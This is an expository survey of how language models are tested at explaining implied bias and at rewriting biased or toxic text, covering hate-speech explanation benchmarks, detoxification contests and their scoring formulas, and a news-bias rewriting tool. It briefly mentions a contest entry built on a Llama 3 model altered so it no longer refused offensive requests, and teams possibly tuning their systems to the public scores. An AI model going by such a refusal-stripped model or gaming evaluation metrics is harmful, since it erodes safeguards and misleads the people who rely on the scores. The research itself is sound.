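A test cannot ask a model to mark the biased word when no single word carries the bias. Sap and colleagues instead asked for the statement that the text implies. In their scheme, an annotator or a model fills in seven fields for each post. In the example, someone posts a complaint that they can't pronounce Korean artists' names.

| Field | Question | Answer for this post |
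|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Could the post offend anyone? | Yes |
| Intent | Did the writer mean to offend? | No |
| Lewdness | Does it contain sexual references? | No |
| Group implication | Does it target a group, or only an individual? | A group |
| Targeted group | Which group? (free text) | Korean people |
| Implied statement | What does it imply about them? (free text) | They "have weird names" |
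| In-group language | Does the writer seem to belong to the group? | No |

Separating offense from intent lets an annotator record a harmful implication without accusing the writer of malice. The last field matters because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly term from a member of the group.

Three crowdworkers annotated each post. They answered the question about groups only if they thought the post might be offensive. For each group they named, they wrote two to four stereotypes in short patterns such as "women are ...". The corpus has 44,671 posts and more than 34,000 distinct pairings of a group with an implied statement.

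Many of these posts are blatant. Nearly a third come from three Reddit forums for deliberately offensive jokes, and another 12,039 come from hate communities. Only 2,011 come from a collection of possible microaggressions, which are small, often unintended slights like the hiring remark. The annotators all lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% of them were White. Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive.

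The researchers then trained two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2, to fill in the fields. GPT-2 scored 78.8 out of 100 for offensiveness and 69.9 for whether a post targeted a group, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. It never recognized in-group language in the final test.

For the two free-text fields, the researchers measured how many words the model's answer shared with the annotators' answers. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, GPT-2 scored 71.3 for the name of the group and 46.5 for the implied statement. These figures are not comparable with the classification scores. The gap between the two fields partly reflects the number of possible answers, since the corpus contains about 1,400 groups and a stereotype can take many more forms.

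Shared words are also a poor sign of shared meaning. "Women are less qualified" differs by only one word from its opposite, "women are more qualified", but shares almost no words with "female candidates don't meet the bar", which means much the same thing. Sap and colleagues therefore inspected some answers by hand. In one joke, a Black student misses the trash can with a paper ball and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators wrote that Black people are supposed to be good at basketball. The model generated "black people are trash", apparently copying the word "trash" from the joke. It identified no target in a complaint about all-female film casts. Its answers were best when the post and the stereotype shared words, which is when an explanation is least needed.

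### Later ways to grade an explanation

Researchers have since built collections devoted to implied hate. *Latent Hatred*, from 2021, consists of tweets from American extremist accounts. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), 6,346 of the collection's 22,056 tweets are implicitly hateful, and each of these comes with a written statement of its underlying meaning. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that models flag explicit hate fairly well but have far more difficulty with implicit hate.

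A detector's accuracy on one collection is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), a small detector trained on *Latent Hatred* scored 77.7% on that collection but 56.9% on the posts collected by Sap and colleagues. A training method that used written statements of what posts imply raised the lower score to only 61.4%.

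Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, grade explanations without a reference text. They give each explanation four marks between 0 and 1 and take the average:

score = (C + Q + G + K) / 4

C is 1 if the explanation states a clear verdict. G is 1 if it names a protected group and, for hateful posts, connects the group to the hateful content. Q tests whether the words that the explanation quotes affected the verdict. The researchers hide those words and measure how far the model's estimated probability of hate moves. For a post the model calls hateful:

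Q = |p(original) − p(quoted words hidden)|

K is 1 if the verdict fits the other marks. For example, a "hateful" verdict needs a named group and a Q of at least 0.3.

OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.881 on a collection of mostly explicit hate and 0.829 on *Latent Hatred*. The drop came mainly from naming the target, where its score fell from 0.980 to 0.776. Larger models did not reliably give better explanations. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma model, the largest was the most accurate on *Latent Hatred*, but the middle one quoted more relevant words.

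The score is evidence of quality. When a model's verdict contradicted the dataset's label, expert annotators agreed with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. But none of the four marks depends on whether the model understood the stereotype. A model that misread the basketball joke as calling Black people trash could still quote the teacher's remark, name the right group and score very well.

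*HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) compares models' interpretations with people's. Its 4,530 comments spread hostility through debunked rumors, such as the claim that some group spread COVID-19 on purpose. For each comment, a model must state the target, the intent and the "implication", meaning the likely effect on society. People wrote their own answers for 500 comments, and the researchers measured how close GPT-4's answers were in meaning to the human ones. GPT-4 passed a 90% similarity threshold on 208 targets, 7 intents and no implications.

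The zero exaggerates the difficulty, because two good 15-word sentences about social effects will seldom match as closely as two targets, which are usually only a word or two long. But implications also scored lower when two people rated 100 of GPT-4's explanations directly on a scale from 1 to 5. Most implications scored between 3 and 4, compared with 4 to 5 for targets.

Smaller models' explanations were often vague rather than wrong. One comment called COVID-19 the "kung-flu", and the reference answer was that it mocked Asian people. A model answered that the writer wanted to spread hateful and fake narratives about the flu, which would fit many other comments. Kasu and colleagues acknowledge that models with a style similar to GPT-4's had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers.

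Human ratings avoid that circularity. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated explanations by Claude and by Llama-based models, and the average ratings for English and French were around 4 out of 5 or higher. Explanations for misclassified texts scored lower on content but often read just as well. They tended to add extra, sometimes irrelevant detail to support the wrong classification, and some overstated the text's toxicity.

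A test of implied stereotypes also needs unbiased controls that mention a stereotype without endorsing it. The stereotype detector in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) raised many false alarms, partly because it had trouble with negated stereotypes. A tool with this fault might flag "Women are not less qualified" as biased and suggest an unnecessary rewrite.

### Rewriting who acts

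Rewriting hidden bias is harder than deleting a loaded word, because the rewrite often has to change the verb or name a person the original left out. *PowerTransformer* (2020) introduced a system that changes how much agency a sentence gives a character, meaning how much the character seems to act on purpose and make things happen. For example, "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". The system hides verbs that a word list marks as high or low in agency, then fills the gaps while raising the probability of verbs with the desired level.

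The system produced the requested level in 86% of test sentences, though it was graded with the same word list that steered it. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but it changed "Allie was failing science class" to "Allie was taking science class", and "headed home" after a party to "stayed home". The researchers intended some change of meaning, because a paraphrase would preserve the passive portrayal. A novelist might accept such edits, but the first would be false in a school report.

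The researchers also applied the system to 767 film scripts, in which men had more agency than women. To bring the two closer to parity, they rewrote only the sentences about women. The method had no rule for when to stop, and the rewritten scripts gave women significantly more agency than men.

### Italian reports on the killing of women

Minnema and colleagues applied rewriting to news about real crimes, to make the perpetrator seem more responsible. They started from 2,734 Italian news articles. In earlier work, 240 people had rated how strongly 400 sentences from these articles blamed the killer, and a program trained on their ratings had scored 7,754 more. The team then matched low-blame and high-blame sentences about the same part of the same case, which gave 2,571 pairs.

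The two sentences in each pair may come from different journalists and include different details, so the high-blame sentence shows the desired perspective but cannot serve as a strict reference rewrite. This also left the team without normal training data, so they trained two copies of mBART, a multilingual text model, one to raise blame and one to lower it, and used each copy's output to train the other. Some versions also received facts about the case, such as the names, the weapon and the couple's relationship. The team gave GPT-3 either a simple instruction, ten randomly chosen pairs, or one of two small sets of examples they had selected.

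Four people then rated rewrites of 50 sentences. Both scores are out of 10.

| System | Perpetrator's responsibility | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| mBART, sentence only | 2.14 | 7.72 |
| mBART, case facts after the sentence | 2.50 | 6.78 |
| mBART, case facts before the sentence | 4.50 | 3.62 |
| GPT-3, simple instruction | 2.77 | 6.52 |
| GPT-3, ten random pairs | 2.08 | 8.17 |
| GPT-3, first selected set | 3.57 | 7.97 |
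| GPT-3, second selected set | 3.84 | 6.60 |

The version of mBART that assigned the most responsibility also strayed furthest from its source. GPT-3 with the first selected set offered the best compromise between assigning responsibility and staying close to the source. The raters came from the researchers' own circle, and Minnema and colleagues call the study a pilot. The raters did not score the original sentences, so their ratings cannot show how much any rewrite raised the blame. The study measures that change with the program trained on readers' earlier ratings, which scored the originals about half a standard deviation below average and the best GPT-3 version slightly above average, well short of the journalists' own high-blame sentences.

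The failures all arise because a sentence that hides the killer often lacks the facts needed to name him. One headline reported that a woman had been found dead at home and that her partner was under suspicion. GPT-3 called him the "principal suspect", a small claim that the headline did not support. The source sentence for GPT-3's invented second murder contained even less information. When mBART was given the facts of that case, it correctly reported who had killed whom, but it dropped the quoted question that made up the original sentence. Some models also added that a killer had no right to live. This assigns blame, but it is the model's opinion, and a newspaper could not print it as a neutral correction.

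A better test would let the model consult the whole article. Even then, some readers want more than active grammar. In *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), annotators of news about feminicide, the killing of women because they are women, give credit for wording such as "he killed his wife" and for mentioning a perpetrator's relevant history of violence. A rewrite of a single sentence can't add that history unless the sentence already includes it.

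### Newer models remove agents too

The closest successor to the Italian study examines how newer models change who is blamed without being asked to. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic retell 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story of about 200 words from an assigned narrator's perspective. Two other models checked each retelling for harmful acts whose agent was no longer identified, causes no longer linked to their effects, and victims and perpetrators whose roles were reversed. They also judged whether the narrator's perspective justified any change they found.

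The agent was removed without justification about six times as often in stories as in summaries. Of the distortions that clearly changed how responsible a perpetrator looked, 67.4% made the perpetrator look less responsible. Narrators described as neutral observers were the most lenient.

Passive verbs without an agent fell from 11.6% of verbs in the articles to 5.9% in the stories, but active verbs can also hide who was responsible. In one article, a man persuaded his former partner to come to his home "and then allegedly raped her". In the retelling, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The verb is active, but its subject is the conversation rather than the man, so a correction tool that only turned passive sentences into active ones would leave the sentence unchanged.

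Fact-checking does not solve the problem either, because removing the man contradicts nothing in the article. At least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in 34% of the 562 stories about graver events that passed a claim-by-claim check. Both judges agreed on the distortion in only 27 stories, so the true rate could be far lower.

Pairs of judges disagreed on 65.9% of the judgments about responsibility that involved a perpetrator, compared with 2.7% of the others. Three of the researchers relabeled 18 cases in which the judges had disagreed about whether a change was justified, and they agreed unanimously on two. Framing also affects model judges. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the framing of Chinese headlines changed how misleading and severe models from four families judged the news to be.

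These retellings were creative tasks, so the figures don't measure how often the same models would hide an agent when asked to correct a text. Nobody appears to have repeated the Italian test with recent models, although these should follow the instruction much better than GPT-3 did.

### From explanation to correction

A model that can explain a fault might still fail to repair it. Minnema and colleagues found an example by accident when they showed GPT-3 pairs of low-blame and high-blame sentences and asked what distinguished them. GPT-3 answered that the low-blame sentences tended to be shorter and didn't explicitly blame the murderer, while the high-blame ones were more direct and did. The researchers found this explanation so plausible that they based their later instructions on it, but the resulting rewrites still scored below 4 out of 10 for responsibility.

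That evidence is suggestive at best. GPT-3 described two groups of sentences but did not identify what was wrong with any particular sentence, and its answer never mentioned missing agents. Some of the rewrites may also have failed because the necessary facts were not available.

A model could correctly explain that the hiring remark presents women as less qualified, yet fail to remove that implication when rewriting it. For example, "We should keep our standards high as we recruit more women" is an undercorrection, because it still implies that recruiting women threatens standards. "We should recruit more women" removes the implication but also the writer's objection. If the stereotype is the writer's whole argument, no rewrite can remove it and preserve the writer's stance.

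An explanation may not describe what the model actually did. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) separates plausibility, which is whether the stated evidence makes sense to a person, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what influenced the model. A plausible explanation is easy to produce for almost any verdict. The training method in *SMARTER* (2025) depends on this, because it has a model write an explanation for the correct label and one for every incorrect label of each post.

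In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested for unreliable reasons by changing only the group mentioned in 421 sentence templates, most of them openly hateful. All four models were at least 95% accurate overall, but one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It tended to call a statement about women personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but cited protected status when the same statement targeted another group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates it got wrong for women.

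A reviewer might well accept "personal dislike" as the model's reason for its verdict on "I really can't stand women like you". Only comparison with a parallel sentence about another group shows that the model applies the rule inconsistently. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the inconsistency. Wang and Song treat the reasons as the model's stated criteria and don't claim that those reasons caused the verdicts.

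There is less evidence about rewriting. In the Wikipedia study, GPT-4 edited differently when it criticized a sentence first, but the study did not check whether each edit followed from the criticism. A direct test would give the model a deliberately wrong explanation, for instance that the fault in the hiring remark is its informal tone, and check whether the rewrite changes to match. None of these studies did this, and none graded explanations and rewrites of the same passages to see whether better explanations come with better rewrites.

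## Toxic posts: how automatic scores judge a rewrite

Most abusive posts use openly offensive words, unlike the remark about hiring women, which implies a stereotype. Text detoxification means rewriting such a post to remove the abuse but keep the content. TextDetox, a research group working on this task, gives the example of rewriting "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!" as "What are you doing? Please leave." The rewrite keeps the question and the demand but drops the writer's opinion of the other person, and people can disagree about whether that opinion was content or abuse.

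Researchers usually limit the task to explicit language. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, define toxic posts as ones with vulgar or profane words, whether or not the message is hostile, and exclude hateful attacks on people or groups. Dang and D'Elia (2025) explain in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* that the task also excludes sarcasm and coded hate speech. The task therefore doesn't require a system to remove a politely worded stereotype. If the hiring remark contained a swear word, a rewrite that deleted only that word could score almost perfectly.

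### Two contests

Most of the evidence comes from two shared tasks, contests where many teams run their systems on the same texts. The 2024 contest covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second contest, which added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

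Each language has 600 test posts, and a person wrote a reference rewrite of each post. The writers had to remove the abuse and keep as much of the content as possible. In 2025 the organizers told them to delete words only when they could find no neutral replacement. For comparison, the organizers scored simple methods, such as returning the post unchanged or deleting every word on a list of obscenities.

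The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines inoffensiveness, preserved meaning and fluency. The automatic figures for the two years are not comparable because the organizers changed the scoring.

| Contest and languages | Scored by | Human rewrites | Best system | Unchanged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, nine languages | Automatic scores | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.126 |
| 2024, nine languages | Crowdworkers | 0.851 | 0.774 | not rated |
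| 2025, same nine | Automatic scores | 0.854 | 0.685 | 0.475 |
| 2025, same nine | Model judge | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.432 |
| 2025, six new | Automatic scores | 0.847 | 0.643 | 0.482 |
| 2025, six new | Model judge | 0.783 | 0.722 | 0.429 |

Human rewrites have the highest average score in every row, but the results differ by language. In the 2024 crowdworker ratings, at least one system beat the human rewrites in English, Spanish, German, Arabic and Russian, but none did in Chinese, Hindi, Ukrainian or Amharic. Small leads are weak evidence of a real difference, because the crowdworkers rated only 100 posts per language and picking the best of about twenty systems after scoring favors the systems.

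Languages with less available text remain harder. In Tatar, the highest-scoring 2025 system added a list of word replacements to a general rewriting model. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) attributes the gap to using one multilingual model for every language, and presents a system built for Tatar. The latest contest TextDetox lists is from 2025, so the figures above do not cover current models.

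### Three scores, multiplied together

The 2024 contest calculated three scores for each rewrite:

- Style is the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the rewrite is not toxic. The classifier is a small model that the organizers trained on 5,000 posts per language, half of them toxic.
- Similarity compares the rewrite with the original post. A program called LaBSE converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical texts score 1.
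- Fluency is a measure called ChrF, which counts the short sequences of characters that the rewrite shares with the human reference.

Despite its name, the third score measures closeness to one person's wording, not how well the rewrite reads.

The joint score multiplies the three for each post and then averages the products over all n posts:

J = (1/n) · Σ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ChrF(rᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the original post, yᵢ is the rewrite and rᵢ is the human reference. The formula printed in the 2024 overview has xᵢ in place of rᵢ in the last term. This must be a mistake, because the overview and the contest's official page, PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, both describe comparing rewrites with human references. The references also get a ChrF of exactly 1.

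An invented post shows how the multiplication works. The scores are invented too, but they are typical of 2024.

| Version | Text (all invented) | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The council has closed the damn pool again, what a stupid decision. | | | | |
| Human reference | The council has closed the pool again, what a bad decision. | | | | |
| Near copy | The council has closed the damned pool again, what a stupid decision. | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
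| Good rewrite | The council shut the pool again, and that was the wrong choice. | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Bland evasion | Some people disagree with a recent decision. | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The near copy (an undercorrection) and the evasion (an overcorrection) both score near zero because one very low factor makes the whole product low. A simple average would give the near copy 0.63 and the evasion 0.50, not far below the good rewrite's 0.77. Multiplying therefore suits this task better than adding the scores, as Madanagopal and Caverlee did with a weighted sum for Wikipedia sentences.

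The good rewrite still gets only 0.40, mainly because it does not copy the reference's wording. This penalty affected the contest. The English system that the crowdworkers rated highest gave examples to Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table compares this system with the program that deletes listed words.

| English system | Scored by | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
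|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi with examples | Automatic scores | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.542 | 0.407 |
| Kimi with examples | Crowdworkers | 0.965 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.907 |
| Word deletion | Automatic scores | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.447 |
| Word deletion | Crowdworkers | 0.848 | 0.630 | 0.880 | 0.470 |

The automatic joint score ranked word deletion above Kimi, but the crowdworkers rated Kimi almost twice as good. The automatic and human similarity scores differ even more. Deleting a few words barely changes the LaBSE score, but it can remove what the sentence was about, as when a headline in Pryzant and colleagues' test lost the word "scandal".

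The contest also had the circularity problem that Islam described for model judges. The team with the best automatic score in 2024 generated several rewrites of each post and chose among them with the contest's own style and similarity models. Crowdworkers ranked its system second. The system they liked best on average used a version of Meta's Llama 3 that no longer refused offensive requests, and it ranked only sixth on the automatic scores. Dementieva and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have tuned their systems to the public scores.

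### The 2025 revision

For 2025 the organizers brought the original post and the human reference into all three scores. A rewrite that the classifier finds more toxic than the original gets a style score of 0, and one that it finds less toxic than the reference gets 1. Similarity became a weighted sum, for which Dang and D'Elia give the weights:

SIM = 0.4 · cos(x, y) + 0.6 · cos(r, y)

XCOMET-lite, a program built to evaluate machine translation, replaced ChrF as the measure of fluency. It uses the original, the rewrite and the reference together to compute its score.

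These rules give human references a large advantage, because the organizers compare each one with itself. In the published results, every reference has a style score of 1, and the component that makes up 60% of its similarity score is perfect by definition. No team beat the human rewrites on the automatic scores in 2025, but that is weak evidence of how good the systems were. The model judge, which did not compare rewrites with the references, scored the best system only 0.01 below the human rewrites in the nine original languages.

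The revision also raised the scores of unchanged copies. In English, a copy scored 0.061 in 2024 and 0.353 under the revised scoring. Under the rules in the 2025 overview, a copy's style score should equal the classifier's estimate of how likely the post is to be harmless, which should be low, yet copies averaged more than 0.5 on style in all fifteen languages. Dang and D'Elia, whose system came first on the automatic scores, give a different style formula in which a copy normally gets at least 0.5, so the scoring code may not match the rules in the overview. In Arabic, copies (0.564) outscored the rewrites of OpenAI's o3-mini (0.498), a model the organizers included for comparison. The model judge ranked them the other way, giving copies 0.446 and o3-mini 0.595.

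### Which scores agree with human raters

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different automatic scores match people's judgments. It used crowdworkers' ratings from the 2024 contest, which cover 16,600 pairs of an original and a rewrite, from 20 systems in nine languages. The crowdworkers judged which of the two texts was more toxic, whether they meant the same thing, and how readable each was. For each score, the researchers calculated a rank correlation with these ratings, which is 1 if the score and the raters put the rewrites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

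ChrF's correlation with rated fluency was close to zero in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. The XCOMET programs did better, but their correlations were weak in German and Hindi and only moderate in Amharic and Russian, so Dang and D'Elia were wrong to call XCOMET's agreement with human fluency ratings near-perfect. The correlations were low partly because the raters seldom found fault. In the ratings that the 2025 organizers used to train their judges, 11,295 of 12,279 rewrites (92%) counted as at least as fluent as the original, which left little variation for any score to predict.

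For preserved meaning, the score that compares the rewrite only with the original matched the raters best in five of the nine languages, ahead of the version that also uses the reference. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that raters may favor rewrites that stay close to the source. A simpler explanation is that the raters never saw the reference. The 2025 contest still gave the reference more weight than the original.

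The new style score agreed with raters better than the old one in every language except English. Of the joint scores Protasov and colleagues compared, the 2024 formula had the lowest correlation in all nine languages.

They also tested six language models as judges without special training and then trained a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, on the human ratings. In the table, "Learned scores" are the revised automatic scores.

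| Quality | Learned scores | Untrained model judges | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Ahead of the untrained judges only in Amharic and Chinese | Llama 3.3 70B best in four languages | Best in English, good in Chinese, weak elsewhere |
| Same meaning | Ahead of the untrained judges in six languages | Behind in most languages | At or near the top except in Spanish and Ukrainian |
| Less toxic | Ahead of the untrained judges only in Chinese | GPT-4.1 mini strong in all languages | Best in five languages |

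No method was best on all three qualities, but the trained judge was the most reliable on toxicity and meaning. The 2025 organizers used it for both and kept XCOMET-lite for fluency. This ranking may not hold on other data. On an older collection of Russian rewrites, the learned toxicity score did better than the language models it was compared with, but the result for Russian in the main test was the opposite.

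The trained judge's test was also easier than practical use would be. Protasov and colleagues trained it on the output of 14 systems and tested it on the other six, but all the systems had rewritten the same 100 posts per language, so the training data included rated rewrites of every test post. The training ratings covered none of the six languages added in 2025. In Hebrew, the judge gave the human rewrites only 0.58 for preserved meaning, compared with 0.91 for the leading system. The Hebrew writers may have changed too much, or the judge may score Hebrew inaccurately. The 2025 contest had no human ratings of the results that could show which explanation is right. The model judge in the test of UnBias-Plus also needs to be checked by people.

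### Overcorrection depends on the similarity score

In the 2024 scoring, a system could keep raising its style score by making a post blander. The 2025 rules removed this incentive by giving a rewrite the full style score once it is less toxic than the reference, but they do not penalize making it even blander. A rewrite that turns "what a stupid decision" into "what an interesting decision" could get the same perfect style score as the reference, so only the similarity score can lower its mark for losing the criticism.

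The similarity score does detect rewrites that lose nearly all of the original meaning. In 2024, one German system produced fluent, mostly inoffensive sentences that had almost nothing to do with the originals. Crowdworkers gave it 0.01 for preserving meaning, and its automatic similarity score was 0.22, far below that of any other German system. Smaller losses of meaning are harder to detect. For example, word deletion in English still received a high similarity score.

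A rewrite can also get a low similarity score without losing any meaning. In English in 2025, o3-mini had an automatic similarity of only 0.768, compared with 0.892 for an unchanged copy, but according to the trained judge it preserved the meaning almost every time (0.995). o3-mini rewords freely, and similarity scores, like edit precision, cannot distinguish rewording from lost content. In Tatar, the same model scored only 0.293 with the judge, so its low automatic similarity (0.556) probably does reflect lost meaning.

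Anger is also part of a post's content, though less obviously. A complaint about a landlord may be angry for good reason, and a calm version understates how serious the writer thinks the problem is. The organizers used another model to check the 600 French references, and it flagged 24.3% for reducing the emotional intensity of the original and 3.3% for losing some of its content. The contest treats most such softening as success. If the references soften the original, a system that imitates them will score well for doing the same.

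The joint score has no separate term for new distortions. To prepare the Hebrew references, people corrected a model's drafts. Their instructions were to avoid softening too much, leaving out key content, adding new information, using inexact synonyms and leaving abuse in place. The model's prompt also ruled out unsolicited advice. In an automatic score, all these faults appear only as a somewhat lower number, so a team that sees only that number can't tell whether its system dropped a detail or made one up.

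### When the classifier is wrong

The style score depends on a classifier that can be badly wrong. In 2024, it gave the human rewrites in Chinese an average of only 0.27, while crowdworkers gave them 0.96. In Hindi the figures were 0.37 and 0.98. The two measures differ slightly, since the crowdworkers judged whether a rewrite was less toxic than the original, while the classifier scored the rewrite alone. But the people who prepared the human rewrites had also checked that they were inoffensive. With a style score this unreliable, the best system in Chinese reached a joint score of only 0.178, and deleting listed words reached 0.175.

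Such errors could come from words that name a topic or a group. A classifier trained on many insults containing the word "gay" may treat the word as a sign of abuse. It may also mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for insults because they resemble insults in the standard language. Suppose the post is "My gay brother is sick of this damn traffic," an invented example. If the classifier reacted to "gay", a rewrite that said only "my brother" would get a higher style score than a faithful one. The score would then reward systems for deleting "gay" along with the swear word.

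The Chinese results fit this explanation, because the posts came from a collection about gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues, but they do not prove it. The classifier did nearly as badly on rewrites of the Hindi posts, which came from a general collection of offensive and profane messages, so it may simply have been weak in both languages. Neither contest reports results by dialect or by the group a post mentions. The 2024 Arabic data included Levantine and Tunisian posts, so the organizers could have compared at least those two dialects.

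The 2025 style rules should reduce the problem. If the classifier marks down a human reference for keeping the word "gay", a rewrite that also keeps the word is compared only with that lower standard. The rules still don't penalize a system for removing the word. Dang and D'Elia worry that detoxification could silence marginalized people who use social media to express dissent, although they did not test this. As a precaution against erasing how people write, the Tatar team's annotators kept each writer's choice of alphabet, so a post written only in Russian letters stayed that way.

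### Posts that are abusive throughout

Rewriting a toxic post only makes sense if something worth keeping remains once the abuse is removed. One post in the 2024 rating task wished beatings and rape on a man. Changing it to "I strongly dislike him" would remove the harm but also most of the meaning. "He deserves to be hurt" would preserve the meaning but still be harmful. The first rewrite would lose points in the joint score for similarity, and the second would lose points for style.

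Less extreme posts can have the same conflict. The instructions for the model judges include two examples of judging whether a rewrite preserves meaning. Asking someone why they "act so bad" is treated as equivalent to asking why they behave like an "asshole", but saying that a party's members "just dont know their stuff" is not treated as equivalent to calling the party a "gang of idiots". Both rewrites turn an insult into milder criticism, and a reasonable person could have judged either one differently.

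The contests mostly avoid the conflict by leaving such posts out:

- For Japanese, a native speaker went through 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600. Most of the others were toxic throughout, and the rest were not toxic at all.
- For Hindi, a researcher marked only 1,007 of 2,328 posts as suitable for rewriting.
- For French, Llama 3.1 decided which posts people would see. In one of the two collections, it rejected about half of the most toxic sentences, compared with 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

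The published scores therefore come from posts that someone had already judged fixable, and the worst posts are underrepresented. A social media company could not select its posts this way, so its tool would also have to detect posts it should refuse to rewrite and send them to a human moderator. The contests give no credit for refusing. They also have no unbiased controls, since all the test posts are supposed to be toxic.

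Protasov and colleagues recommend that detoxification tools offer suggestions and leave the final choice to the user. This would protect a writer whose justified anger the tool has softened, but a writer who only wants to insult someone would have no reason to accept the suggestion.

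## News articles: detection, explanation and rewriting in one test

The detoxification contests scored only the rewrite. An editor checking a news story also needs to know which phrases a model flagged and why, so they can reject a bad correction before publication. UnBias-Plus, the review assistant that Radwan and colleagues describe, detects biased phrases, explains the problem and rewrites them in the same text, but it does not check facts. The Vector Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Toronto, released it for free on June 30 for newsrooms, personnel departments, health services and others.

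### From a marked phrase to a full rewrite

UnBias-Plus gives the text to a small language model with fixed instructions, which the Vector Institute's *How it works* summarizes. The model labels the whole text biased or unbiased and rates how severe the bias is from 1 to 5. It copies each biased phrase exactly and adds a type, a severity (low, medium or high), a short reason and a replacement. It then rewrites the whole text in neutral language. Ordinary software searches the original for each copied phrase so that it can be highlighted on screen.

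The seven types of bias are loaded language, dehumanizing framing, false generalizations, framing bias, euphemism or its opposite, politically charged terms, and sensationalism. They overlap, since a phrase like "tax scheme" could reasonably count as loaded, politically charged or sensational.

The worked example in the Vector Institute's *What it does* is a sentence with two claims, that a senator's "reckless tax scheme will devastate working families" and that "everyone knows the opposition always caves at the last minute".

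| Marked phrase | Type and severity | Reason, in short | Wording in the full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| reckless tax scheme | Loaded language, high | Calls the policy irresponsible before any analysis | proposed tax plan |
| devastate | Loaded language, high | Implies that severe harm is certain | significantly affect |
| everyone knows | Framing, medium | Passes off an unsupported claim as common knowledge | commentators have noted |
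| always | Framing, medium | Treats a tendency as a certainty | often |

The model's reasons are sensible, but its rewrite is worse. "Devastate" meant that the plan would hurt working families. "Significantly affect" could also describe a large tax cut for them, so the rewrite loses the writer's criticism along with the exaggeration. The model correctly explained that the claim had no support, but it then added a new distortion by inventing support with "commentators have noted", when the original mentions no commentators. Deleting "everyone knows" would have been safer.

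The rewrite also turns "caves at the last minute" into a change of position "late in negotiations". The model had not marked that phrase, and it was instructed to modify only what it had marked. A user who reviewed only the highlighted phrases would miss this edit.

The Vector Institute gives a shorter example on the project's homepage, in which a committee "described the applicant as bossy" and the rewrite changes "bossy" to "authoritative". Most people would take "authoritative" as praise. The sentence also reports the committee's opinion, so if the committee did use the word "bossy", the rewrite makes an accurate report false. Both examples are promotional and don't show how often such errors occur, but an institute would normally pick examples it considers good.

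### The sentences in the test

Radwan and colleagues took their test material from BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"), a dataset that Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*. It contains 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from left, center and right American news outlets, published between January 2017 and June 2020. The experts were master's students whom Spinde's team trained to distinguish biased wording from merely polarizing language. For the first three weeks, the students had to justify their labels in weekly discussions, and the team discarded the work of one who could not.

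Five students labeled each sentence. Each student marked the biased words and then judged the sentence as a whole. The majority judgment became the sentence's label, and a word counted as biased if at least two of the five students had marked it.

Training led the students to mark fewer words than crowdworkers had marked in the same 1,700 sentences, 1,530 compared with 3,283. Agreement on whether a sentence was biased rose from 0.21 among the crowdworkers to 0.39 among the students, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.40 for the full collection, which is higher than in earlier collections but still low. A model's answer that differs from BABE's label may well match the labels of one or two of the five students.

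BABE also limits what the test can show about articles, because its items are single sentences, while the public version of UnBias-Plus accepts up to about 750 words. BABE has no column for the type of bias or the reason for it. Radwan and colleagues scored the marked words, the replacements and the full rewrites, but not the explanations.

### What a 60% reduction in bias means

The headline figure is bias reduction. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, rates the bias of the original and of the rewrite on a scale from 0 to 5. The project's leaderboard, also published by the Vector Institute, gives the formula:

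bias reduction = (b₀ − b₁) / b₀

Here b₀ is the original's score and b₁ is the rewrite's. If the score falls from 4 to 1.5, the reduction is 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. The reduction is negative if the judge scores the rewrite as more biased than the original.

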